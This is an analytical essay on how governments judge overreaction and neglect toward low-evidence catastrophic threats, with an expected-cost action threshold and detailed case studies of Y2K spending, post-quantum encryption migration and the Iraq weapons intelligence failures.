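# How States Respond to Catastrophic Threats When the Evidence Is Thin

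## What counts as overreaction or neglect when the evidence is thin?

Governments regularly hear warnings about disasters that have never happened, or that are so rare that nobody can estimate their likelihood with much confidence. Some governments have spent heavily, or gone to war, over a danger that turned out not to exist, while others were warned of a real danger and did little. Political scientists study these failures as overreaction and under-reaction. The subject has become more important with claims that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, because there too the evidence is indirect and experts disagree widely about the odds. Those claims can be compared with five earlier warnings.

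### The five cases

The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, arose because programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. On 1 January 2000, a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate or stop. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the code, and the date passed with mostly minor failures.

In 2002 and early 2003 the American and British governments said that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was again seeking nuclear ones. They led an invasion in March 2003, and the inspectors who then searched the country found no stockpiles of these weapons.

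Unlike the other four threats, pandemics recur, at irregular intervals and with very different death tolls. The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, while the 2009 swine flu was mild for most who caught it. Covid-19 then killed millions, many of them in countries that had drawn up pandemic plans years before.

An asteroid a kilometre or more across could cause global damage, but none has struck the Earth in recorded history. The United States has nevertheless paid astronomers to look for them since the 1990s. In 2022, NASA flew a spacecraft into a small asteroid as a test and succeeded in changing its path.

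In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease, and in 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. Scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules in 1975, and American authorities later relaxed those rules as the feared harm did not appear.

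### Judging the decision and judging the threat

An overreaction is a response that imposes much greater burdens than the threat justified, given what people could know at the time. Neglect, which most scholars call under-reaction, is a response that was too small or too late by the same standard. False alarms and misses depend instead on how the threat turned out. A false alarm is a warning or action against a threat that was not real, or was far smaller than people claimed. A miss is a real threat that drew no warning or no adequate action.

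A false alarm is different from an overreaction. A government that buys a modest stock of vaccine against an outbreak that then dies out has acted on a false alarm, but it may have acted sensibly. A state can also overreact to a real threat. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist at King's College London, gives the American "war on terror" as an example in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (2016). He cites estimates of its cost ranging from $1.6 trillion, for military operations alone, to $4.4 trillion, and calls spending on that scale disproportionate to the risk of terrorism.

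Writers on health and environmental regulation borrow their terms from statistics. The European Environment Agency, in its series *Late lessons from early warnings*, calls a regulation a false positive if officials adopted it as a precaution and it later turned out to be unnecessary. This definition identifies false alarms by their outcome. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, point out that most of the cases in the series are false negatives, in which early warnings existed and nobody acted. Critics of the precautionary principle (a family of rules holding that lack of proof is no reason to delay action against a serious threat) expect false positives to multiply wherever regulators apply it. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that had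 been described as false positives, and had to define the term before they could judge which were authentic. Even an authentic false positive would not automatically be an overreaction, since the officials responsible may have had good reason to act on what they knew.

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has done most to turn these words into concepts that scholars can apply across policy fields. In *Proportionate and disproportionate policy responses to climate change*, Maor, Tosun and Jordan (2017) call a response proportionate if its costs fit its benefits and its means fit its ends. An overreaction imposes costs that are too high for the benefits. An under-reaction yields less net utility, meaning benefits minus costs, than some other policy would have yielded. Read literally, the definition of under-reaction also covers overreactions, since they too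 yield less net utility than a better policy would have. Maor also describes under-reaction as a slow, insufficient or absent response to a rise in risk, which narrows the definition.

The choice of comparison matters too. In *Incomplete assessments*, a study of how medical journals judged Covid-19 policy, Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026) measure under-reaction against the status quo instead of against a better policy. On their wording, a weak programme that improves slightly on doing nothing doesn't count as under-reaction, though it does on Maor's. His standard seems more useful for threats where states usually fail by making only a token effort.

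### Where the error can lie

Meyer distinguishes several mistakes a state can make. It can misjudge how probable or how severe a threat is. It can get the scale of the response wrong by committing too many or too few resources. It can get the scope wrong by designing a response that backfires or creates serious new risks elsewhere. It can also act too early or too late. Meyer sorts six cases into this scheme.

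| What the state misjudged | Neglect | Overreaction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Too low: attacks of 11 September 2001; Ukraine, 2014 | Too high: Icelandic ash cloud, 2010 |
| Severity | Too low: financial crisis, 2008; attacks of 11 September 2001 | Too high: swine flu, 2009 |
| Scope of response | Financial crisis, 2008 | Iraq, 2003; Icelandic ash cloud, 2010 |
| Scale of response | Ukraine, 2014 | Iraq, 2003; swine flu, 2009 |
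| Timing | Too late | Too early |

Swine flu shows why it helps to assess probability and severity separately. By Meyer's account, the World Health Organization correctly judged how far the virus would spread. But it failed to recognise and announce early enough that the virus was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted as a result. More surprisingly, Meyer lists the Iraq war as an error of response, not of threat assessment, because he holds that American intelligence was largely correct given the available information and that politicians distorted it. That is a generous view of the intelligence, and anyone who rejects it would have to enter Iraq in the first row of the table as well. Meyer warns that real cases do not fit neatly into the cells, and that one case may show both kinds of mistake at different times.

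### The action threshold

Neither scheme yet tells an official how much precaution a given threat deserves. For that some arithmetic is needed. Let p be the probability of the disaster over some period and L the loss if it comes. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the loss, either by making the disaster less likely or by making it less harmful. A state that does nothing faces an expected loss of pL. A state that takes the precaution pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The precaution is the cheaper course when

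C + p(1 − r)L < pL

which reduces to C < prL, or

p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability above which the precaution is worth its cost. Meteorologists have used a simpler version, with r equal to 1, since the 1950s. If a city can avoid $1 million of losses from an overnight snowfall by paying $4,000 in overtime, it should call out its crews whenever the chance of snow exceeds 0.4%. The crews usually won't be needed, but the policy will still save money over the years.

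Suppose a state facing a much larger threat can spend $1 billion to halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The threshold probability is $1 billion divided by half of $1 trillion, or 0.2%. If one group of experts puts the probability at 1% and another at 0.1%, the precaution saves an expected $5 billion on the first estimate but only $500 million, half its cost, on the second. Whether the precaution is worth its cost therefore depends on which group is right, and a tenfold disagreement is not large for an event nobody has seen.

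Waiting to see which group is right does not help much either. If both figures are annual probabilities, the first group expects a quiet year 99% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time, so a quiet year is only slight evidence for the second group's estimate. It would take roughly 250 quiet years in a row to shift the odds in the second group's favour by a factor of ten.

The dispute does not always matter, though. If the same protection cost $100 million, the threshold would fall to 0.02% and both groups would favour buying it. At $10 billion, the threshold would be 2% and both would refuse. This suggests a reasonable way to define "overreaction" and "neglect". A state clearly overreacted if its response cost far more than it was worth even at the highest probability a well-informed person could have defended at the time. It clearly neglected the threat if it refused a precaution that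 was worth its cost even at the lowest such probability. In the example, spending $20 billion on the protection would be overreaction, and refusing to spend $100 million would be neglect. In many cases between these two, the evidence did not settle the matter, and anyone who gives a confident verdict is relying on an estimate of p that others could reasonably have rejected.

Meyer's categories correspond fairly closely to the terms of the formula. Probability is p, severity is L and scale is C. An error of scope shows up as a small r, or as side effects that belong in C. Officials left out most of C when they responded to the ash cloud of April 2010. Aviation authorities followed a long-standing rule to avoid volcanic ash at any concentration, which amounts to an action threshold of zero. Flights fell by more than 80% in three days, which cost the industry over $1.7 billion, according to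 figures Meyer cites. Once the costs were clear, the authorities changed how they measured the ash and reopened the airspace in stages.

Timing is harder to fit into the formula, because r usually falls as the evidence improves. In Meyer's example, forecasting an attack six months ahead would leave the most options open but is very difficult. Forecasting it a few hours ahead is much easier, but few effective options remain by then. The formula also treats a loss of $1 trillion as a thousand times worse than a loss of $1 billion, which is doubtful for disasters that a society could not recover from. Finally, it needs a value for p, though other decision rules exist for cases where no one can estimate p even roughly.

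### Why the outcome is a poor guide

Someone who buys the $1 billion precaution when the true probability is 1% has decided well, even though in most years it will prevent nothing. So has someone who declines it when the true probability is 0.1%, even though a catastrophe will follow about once in a thousand years. Psychologists use the term outcome bias for judging a decision by its result. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to overestimate, once we know what happened, how much people could have foreseen.

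Hindsight can make states look more neglectful than they were. Meyer cites research that re-examined the early warnings of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which many writers have described as good and plentiful. It found that some lacked specificity or credibility and that others hardly qualified as warnings. Meyer's own definition of failure is meant to guard against hindsight. It counts only failures to use the knowledge and means available at the time, and so excludes mistakes that nobody could have avoided. By that standard, an order for swine flu vaccine in the first weeks of the 2009 outbreak, before anyone had reliable death rates, should be judged differently from an identical order some months later, even if the doses from both were eventually destroyed. The standard is hardest to apply to novel threats. Meyer notes that theories about them are untested, so one can assess beforehand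 only how much confidence experts have in the evidence and how well their models have done in the past.

Successful prevention also looks like wasted effort because it leaves no disaster to see, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. In the arithmetic above, if the state takes the precaution and halves the probability of disaster, it will take about 500 quiet years, instead of 250, to move the odds between the two groups of experts by the same factor of ten. The better the protection, the less anyone learns from the quiet years that follow. Maor's *Disproportionate policy response* makes the more general point that calling a response disproportionate means comparing it with a proportionate response that never took place.

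The paradox does not by itself justify whatever a government spent, though it is sometimes used that way. One would expect a quiet New Year's Day in 2000 whether the repairs had worked or most of the faults had been trivial. Telling these apart requires other evidence, such as what engineers found when they tested unrepaired systems, or how countries that did little fared. The amount of such evidence varies widely. The invasion of Iraq let inspectors look for the weapons directly. The paradox does not apply to an asteroid survey, which prevents nothing by itself. If astronomers track an object and find that it will miss the Earth, they have learned that this particular threat was not there.

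Reviewers can also bias the verdict on a disaster response by looking for only one kind of error. Bavli and colleagues examined the *Lancet* commission's report on Covid-19 and 25 *BMJ* articles assessing the British, Canadian and American responses, and found that the general message was that governments should have done more. References to harm from the measures, such as lost schooling, made up less than 1% of the text in the *BMJ* articles (38 words out of 13,033 in the Canadian series), and none of those articles weighed the harms against the benefits. A word count is a crude measure, and several of the articles had narrower subjects, such as prisons or vaccine supply. Three of the four researchers had also been making the same complaint in the *BMJ* since 2020. The count shows that these reviews could hardly have detected an overreaction, but not that lockdowns were one. Meyer sees the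 same bias in research on intelligence failures, and fears that if every inquiry recommends more warnings and earlier action, states will end up with more warnings than they can act on.

### Proportionate to what?

Maor no longer treats every disproportionate response as a mistake. In *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, Maor (2019) argues that leaders who are vulnerable to voters sometimes overreact on purpose, to claim credit or pander to opinion, and sometimes under-react on purpose, to avoid blame. Maor, Tosun and Jordan consider Germany's decision to close its nuclear reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan a classic example of politicians moving fast to turn a debate to their advantage.

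In *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, Daugbjerg and McConnell argue that much of what scholars call disproportionate policy can also be proportionate politics. Leaders perceive political threats as well as policy threats, and a response that looks out of scale with the policy problem may fit the political danger. The German decision can be read this way, because Fukushima arguably changed the electoral danger to the government more than the physical danger from German reactors.

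This is a persuasive account of why governments act as they do, but a weaker objection to the concept, because it changes what the response is measured against. A measure can suit a minister's prospects exactly and still harm the public much more than the threat justified. C and L stand for the public's losses, so whether the German closure was justified does not depend on what it did for the government at the polls. The argument does show, however, that a disproportionate response is not proof of a misjudged threat. This matters for remedies, because better forecasts would help a government that got p wrong but not one that had p right and was looking after its own position.

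Political and public threats do overlap in one case, a panic. Maor, Tosun and Jordan observe that leaders may then overreact deliberately to restore confidence within days. If fear itself is causing the damage, as in a bank run, a show of force that calms people reduces a real loss, and its effect belongs in rL. Maor, in *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, therefore describes overreaction as both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation, with perceived costs and benefits counting alongside objective ones. Meyer does not go that far. He agrees that it is worth studying how politicians and the press come to label something a fiasco, but thinks scholars can and should check the label against their own assessment. His caution seems right for threats with thin evidence, because public alarm is a harm worth counting but is poor evidence about p.

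## Was the money spent on Y2K wasted?

Nobody seriously disputes that the date fault existed in business software. In the early 1960s computer memory cost about $1 a byte, and programs and data were entered on punched cards that held 80 characters each, so storing years without the "19" saved a significant amount of money. Programmers knew about the defect but expected their software to be out of use long before 2000. Much of it survived, and many newer programs kept the two-digit format because they had to exchange data with it.

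*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, shows how storing years as two digits could cause errors. July 1998 and July 2005 are seven years apart, but a program that stored the years as 98 and 05 could calculate the difference as 93. A bank that used this figure to work out the interest on a loan would get nonsense, and so would any other program that relied on the answer. Some computers had already rejected credit cards that expired in 2000 or later, treating them as almost a century out of date.

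### From mainframes to lifts

This argument was sound for payrolls, accounts and other records full of dates, most of them kept on mainframes, the large central computers of banks and government departments. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the scare in 1999, describes in *The Y2K scare* (2005) how people then extended the argument to personal computers and later to electronic devices of every kind. A 1998 briefing from the House of Commons Library listed lifts, fax machines, vending machines, safes and vehicles among the equipment at risk. Such devices contain embedded chips, small processors that control the machine around them. The OECD's *The Year 2000* (1998), a draft report for the governments of the richer countries, cited expert estimates that the world had up to 25 billion of these chips and that 1% to 3% of embedded systems would fail. With 25 billion chips,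 that would have meant 250 million to 750 million failures, many in places nobody had listed.

Few of these devices need to know what year it is. Quiggin points out that a machine that needed the correct date to run would already have failed whenever someone changed its battery, because losing power resets the clock. Designers of dangerous equipment also try not to depend on complicated software, which is why the gates at a level crossing drop shut if the power goes off. Anyone could have made these arguments before 2000, but they assume competent designers, and by early 1999 engineers had found date faults in medical devices, water and electricity controls and runway lighting. However, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national repair programmes under United Nations auspices, an embedded "failure" often meant that operators got wrong information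 while the service continued.

### The response and its cost

In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion to oversee federal agencies and press states, companies and other governments to act. Federal repairs were late but then moved quickly. In May 1997 only 21% of the main departments' mission-critical systems, those they could not work without, were ready for the new date. By December 1999 the figure was 99.9%, according to the GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditors.

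The Senate Special Committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), estimated that the United States spent about $100 billion, $8.5 billion of it federal. The consultancy Gartner put the American total at $150 billion to $225 billion. In a 2009 retrospective, the online magazine Slate gave a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion. These figures are imprecise, and many organisations had simply allowed a dollar for every line of code. The totals also include equipment that organisations would have bought anyway a few years later. If a company replaced a computer in 1998 instead of 2001, Y2K cost it only the expense of buying three years early. The cost C in the action threshold was therefore lower than the headline figures, though nobody has worked out by how much.

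Some systems did fail at the rollover. A Pentagon ground station could not process satellite intelligence and returned to full operation only on 3 January. Wind-shear alerts for aircraft stopped at eight sites for about two hours. Medicare contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers that had not upgraded their software. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) describes a conference later in January where Y2K managers from governments and large companies compared results. They classed 80% of failures as insignificant, 16% as brief interruptions of service and 4% as significant interruptions.

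### The case that most of it was wasted

Quiggin's main evidence is that places that did little fared about as well as those that did more. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italian repairs covered only critical systems. A British group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year, but nothing serious happened there. Defenders of the spending replied that countries that did little had fewer computers. Quiggin calls that absurd for Italy, and adds that if the usual account of the fault was right, countries with older machines should have suffered more.

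Small firms allow a similar comparison within one country. In February 1999 the Senate committee cited a survey in which more than 40% of America's 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing. The President's Council later received relatively few reports of failures among them. This is in some ways better evidence than Italy's experience, because these firms faced the same conditions as better-prepared American firms. But they also depended on banks and power companies that had made repairs, and few of them ran old mainframes.

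Quiggin concludes from such cases that fix on failure (leaving a system alone and repairing it only if it breaks) would have worked for most organisations. The exceptions were a few critical systems that had to run continuously. His strongest evidence comes from the President's Council itself, which cited surveys in which over 70% of companies had experienced Y2K faults before the rollover, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

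Quiggin also used the record from 1999 to estimate how many critical systems would fail in 2000. Some faults were bound to appear early, because many programs process future dates and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. Gartner estimated that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even if all further repairs stopped.

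That inference is weaker than it looks. Organisations were already repairing their critical systems, so the good record of 1999 was partly a result of the repairs and could not show what would happen to unrepaired systems. Quiggin says that some organisations entered their 2000 financial year poorly prepared and had no serious trouble. This is more relevant, but he doesn't say how many or what kind of systems they ran.

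Gartner's percentage also covered failures of every kind, and its forecast was that embedded systems would fail mostly at the rollover itself. The year 1999 was therefore a much better test of accounting software than of power stations. Even for the systems it did test, the absence of critical failures that year did not rule out some later. Suppose that critical failures were independent of one another and that 35% of them were due in 1999. If about nine were expected in all, there was still a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 1999, with five or six left to come. Five or six regional blackouts would have been well worth preventing, but they would have been nothing like the collapse that some people were predicting. Officials seem to have given too little weight to the quiet months of 1999 as evidence against such a collapse.

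### Why late starters did well

The calm abroad surprised the Senate committee too, and its final report gives several explanations. Foreign organisations did more repair work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders had realised. They also worked faster, because they could borrow tools and knowledge from countries that had started early. Many set their computers' clocks back, which kept the machines running but postponed the repair. Others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty. Many faults also went unreported, since no company or government gained by publicising them. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

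Italy had made more repairs than its government knew about. Its coordinator, appointed in late 1998, had no office or staff for several months. When he began asking the main utilities about their systems, they told him the work was done. Multinational companies had probably been working with Italian utilities and other key businesses to protect their own operations, an explanation Umpleby heard at the January conference. Italy also had some small failures. The Senate committee's list, which it could not verify item by item, includes problems with courthouse systems in Naples and Venice and a court in Bari that accidentally erased its 1999 data.

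These explanations show that Italy did make repairs, but they also support a good deal of Quiggin's argument. Late starters did well partly because the work had become cheap. Repairing mainframe code cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996, and forecasters expected over $4 by 1998. Instead, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, the price fell to a few pennies as automated tools improved. Early testers had also learned that serious embedded faults occurred in only a small number of situations, so others didn't need to check the rest.

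Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia did not copy Italy. One answer is that somebody had to pay for the first tools and tests, and the countries most dependent on computers had the most to lose by waiting. This supports early work on critical systems, but it is a weak argument for checking everything else in 1999, when the early results were in. Unreported faults also do little to justify the spending, since faults too small for anyone to mention are the kind an organisation can fix as they appear.

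The Center also compared spending across 50 countries, adjusting for the number of automated systems in each. Its index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center attributes the gap to greater dependence on computers in the countries that spent more, more visible costs in some places, and the falling price of repair. Those factors could explain much of the gap, but the index doesn't measure what Sweden got for the extra money.

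### What engineers found

The most direct evidence that repairs mattered would be serious faults that engineers found in critical systems before the date, and some accounts describe such faults. According to Umpleby, it emerged in the spring of 1999 that the systems monitoring nuclear reactors in Russia and Ukraine could not handle the year 2000. Without repairs, operators would have had to shut the reactors down in winter, and a reactor needs electricity to cool its core for months after it stops. The hotlines between the White House and the Kremlin also needed repair. In Charlotte, North Carolina, the emergency telephone system broke down during a Y2K test three days before the rollover. Slate reported that American utilities told the Senate their work had prevented widespread failures.

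An anonymous software engineer, commenting on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, also describes finding faults that would have affected pathology laboratories serving millions of patients in Queensland. A laboratory that waited for a failure would have faced a growing backlog of perishable blood samples, some needing urgent tests, while its engineers looked for the cause. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, and the utilities had an interest in defending their spending. Still, these accounts show clearly where fix on failure stops being sensible.

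In the same discussion, Quiggin agrees that the repairs succeeded in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, but he criticises the work done elsewhere. He had sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no such systems, yet the official advice included checking its microwave ovens. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much of the money went on critical systems, and neither has the figures. Leon Kappelman, a professor of information systems who worked on the preparations, told Slate his guess was that 80% to 90% of the spending was on target.

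### Why good news about chips changed so little

In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters still expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. If the world had 25 billion chips, the expected number of failures fell from at least 500 million to 250,000. A check that was barely worth its cost at a 2% failure rate would have been worth doing at the new rate only if it cost 1/2,000 as much.

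Spending did not fall to match, partly because the news came with three months or less to go, when most large organisations had already done the work. The fear about chips did a great deal to spread alarm, but chips were a small part of the cost, so dropping that fear could not have saved most of the money. One forecast in the OECD draft put the worldwide cost of Y2K at $1.6 trillion. Replacing chips made up about $76 billion of that, or less than 5%, while repairing software and databases accounted for nearly $1 trillion.

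The delay in the news is harder to excuse, given that people had been searching for embedded faults since 1997. Companies were reluctant to tell each other what they found. In early 1999 the Senate committee reported that the reasons they gave most often were fear of lawsuits and loss of competitive advantage. Congress had passed a law in October 1998 to protect companies that made Y2K disclosures in good faith, but the Cooperation Center found that most private organisations still kept the details in their databases to themselves. Companies were often still paying to test equipment, such as pump controllers, that an engineer elsewhere had already tested and found harmless.

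### Blame and lawsuits

Faster news might not have helped much, because few managers had a reason to act on it. In Quiggin's account, a manager who argued for fix on failure and turned out to be right would save the organisation some money but gain little personally. If a system broke down, for whatever reason, that manager would take the blame. A manager who ordered a complete repair avoided that risk, since people could credit the repair for a quiet New Year (the preparedness paradox again). Y2K managers therefore had to fear only a miss, unlike intelligence agencies, which critics attack sometimes for misses and sometimes for false alarms.

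The courts made this worse, especially in the United States. Jurors have little sympathy for a company that knew of a small risk and ignored it. Y2K was easy to explain to them, and ordinary software could be completely repaired, though at great expense. A company that skipped the repair would have had almost no defence if its systems then failed. Some forecasters estimated that Y2K litigation would cost $1 trillion, but nobody sued a company for spending too much. Managers therefore had reason to act on much smaller risks than made sense for the public. In July 1999 Congress passed an act to discourage frivolous Y2K suits, but by then most organisations had made their decisions.

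According to Umpleby, repairs also usually cost less than 1% of an organisation's operating revenue, so managers could spend first and adjust their budgets later. Quiggin gives less weight to lobbying by consultants, who he thinks amplified the alarm and profited from it but did not start it.

He also thinks the threat of lawsuits helps explain why only English-speaking countries had a large-scale scare. The spending figures don't fit this very well. Sweden came top of the Cooperation Center's index, and some analysts cited by the Senate committee thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States. Lawsuits probably raised American spending, but one-sided blame inside organisations seems the better general explanation, because it doesn't depend on a country's courts.

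### The missing review

No government worked out afterwards which parts of the spending had been worthwhile. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and published a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits. The Senate committee relied on research and testimony from 1998 and early 1999 to judge the American effort justified, but did not estimate the value of the damage avoided. The GAO drew lessons about management. Slate found in 2009 that no other public, private or academic body had looked into the matter since.

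Forecasts from the time provide a rough check on whether the spending was justified. The $100 billion Americans spent was a little over 1% of one year's national output. Most studies the OECD collected in 1998 expected Y2K to cost economies between 0.3% and 1.1% of output over two years. Edward Yardeni, chief economist of Deutsche Bank Securities, saw a 70% chance of a recession as bad as that of 1973–74, when American output fell by 3.7%. These forecasts allowed for repairs already under way, so the expected damage without any repairs must have been higher. A well-informed person in 1998 could reasonably have thought that doing nothing would cost more than $100 billion. The American programme as a whole was therefore not clearly an overreaction, though checking microwave ovens was, and much of the checking of minor devices during 1999 probably was too.

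### A similar repair with no fixed date

Governments now have to search through old computer systems again. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, so organisations have to find and replace the vulnerable methods. An executive order of June 2026 gives American agencies until 2035 to finish, but their most important systems must have new methods for setting up secret keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031.

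The pressure increased on 2 December 2026, when American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their replacements at once. A day later NIST (2026), which sets American civilian standards, said it remained confident in its new quantum-resistant methods. It urged organisations to move faster and prioritise high-risk systems, the kind where Y2K repairs had done the most good.

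Fix on failure is a worse option for encryption than it was for Y2K. A company with a date fault would usually notice the wrong dates and could correct them. A spy who breaks a code hides the fact, and no later repair can protect messages the spy has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can break the encryption. For secrets that must last for decades, the damage may already have begun. The argument is much weaker for data that will no longer matter in a month.

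Unlike Y2K, the encryption work has no fixed date that will end it and show how it went. Outsiders have little information because the agencies did not say which methods the discoveries affect. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns that people without solid information are panicking, and that carrying out a major computer upgrade in a panic is expensive. Y2K supports this warning, because by the time politicians took up the problem in the late 1990s, organisations had lost the chance to correct their dates cheaply during ordinary upgrades. The NSA now similarly advises that buyers who do not insist on quantum-resistant protection in new equipment may need costly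 replacements later.

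## How did weak evidence about Iraqi weapons support a war?

American intelligence agencies could not check Iraq for weapons the way engineers could test their own equipment for date faults. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the Gulf War of 1991 he obstructed the United Nations inspectors who came to disarm him. Once the inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no sources of its own in Iraq reporting on weapons.

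In September 2002, while Congress debated attacking Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the intelligence agencies' joint judgment. The Senate Intelligence Committee later noted, in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, that the agencies had never written one devoted to Iraq's weapons. They finished this one in about three weeks, although such estimates normally take months. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and found that nearly all the estimate's main claims were wrong.

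| What the agencies claimed | Their confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had chemical weapons | High | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and there was no credible sign of later production |
| Iraq had biological weapons | High | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and there were no mobile factories |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | The programme ended in 1991 and Iraq's ability to restart it decayed |
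| Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN range limit | High | Correct |

The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam hoped to make chemical weapons again once the UN lifted its sanctions. The agencies had been much less sure about the questions closest to the case for war. In the estimate's declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), they expressed low confidence about when Saddam would use such weapons, whether he would secretly attack the United States and whether he would arm al-Qaeda.

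### From suspicion to presumption

President Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, to find out how the intelligence agencies had gone wrong. *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of the commission's report, traces the agencies' overestimate of Iraq's weapons to an earlier underestimate. In November 1990 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents, and it later admitted to about 30,000.

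Meyer suggests that institutions often overreact or under-react because they have learned the wrong lesson from an earlier incident. Iraq is a good example. Analysts had correctly learned that Iraq could hide a large weapons programme, but they then took a lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding one. Critics had also just attacked the agencies for missing the plot of 11 September 2001, so the agencies had more reason to fear missing another threat than raising a false alarm.

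The Commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, but it criticized analysts for letting the suspicion become a presumption, so that they began to demand proof that Iraq had no weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said they could have reached that conclusion only if a very well-placed and reliable source had told them. Several sources did say before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers dismissed this as disinformation. In twelve years the agencies wrote no papers on the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his stocks.

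One CIA memorandum argued that "years of fruitless searches" by the UN inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden its mobile laboratories. But failed searches should have made analysts less confident that the laboratories existed. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a secret laboratory exists and thinks a search would miss a real one 70% of the time. One empty search should lower the probability to 74%, and five independent ones should lower it to 40%. If the analyst assumes that Iraq can always hide the laboratory, the probability stays at 80% however many searches fail. Iraq's record of deception justified assuming that searches would often miss a laboratory, but not that they always would.

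### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. Most agencies sided with the CIA, and the tubes became the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

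The Commission believed analysts could have settled this question with facts they had or could easily have obtained. The tubes had the same material and exact dimensions as those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's rocket specialists, whose opinion had reassured the CIA, did not know that rocket's dimensions. Iraq had copied the rocket from an Italian model, and in September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story.

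The CIA's case had some basis. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be made to work in a centrifuge, and the precision Iraq demanded seemed excessive for a rocket. But the Survey Group later attributed much of that demand to engineers who feared their superiors and hoped that tighter specifications would fix inaccurate rockets. The tubes were also a poor choice for enrichment, and Iraq wanted enough of them for at least 100,000 centrifuges, which the Energy Department said was more than any country seeking the bomb had ever run.

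The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. These reports came from forged documents, one of which referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. State Department analysts voiced doubts in October 2002, but the CIA went months without checking the documents. The UN's nuclear inspectors recognised the forgery as soon as they received copies.

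### Curveball

Nearly all the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed on its reports, but would not let American officers interview him. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 of these reports without trying to check whether he was reliable, because it thought its role was only to pass them on. CIA analysts believed him because his descriptions were detailed and technically plausible, and because they already expected Iraq to be hiding something. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that his mobile laboratories supposedly took, the analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

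In the estimate, the agencies attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to several sources. Besides Curveball, three people had each supplied one report, and the DIA had already declared one of them a fabricator. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the foreign intelligence service warned him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator too. Officers in his division then argued against relying on Curveball, but the analysts prevailed. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about these doubts before he presented Curveball's claims to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he warned the CIA's director and deputy director before the speech, but both say they remember no such warning.

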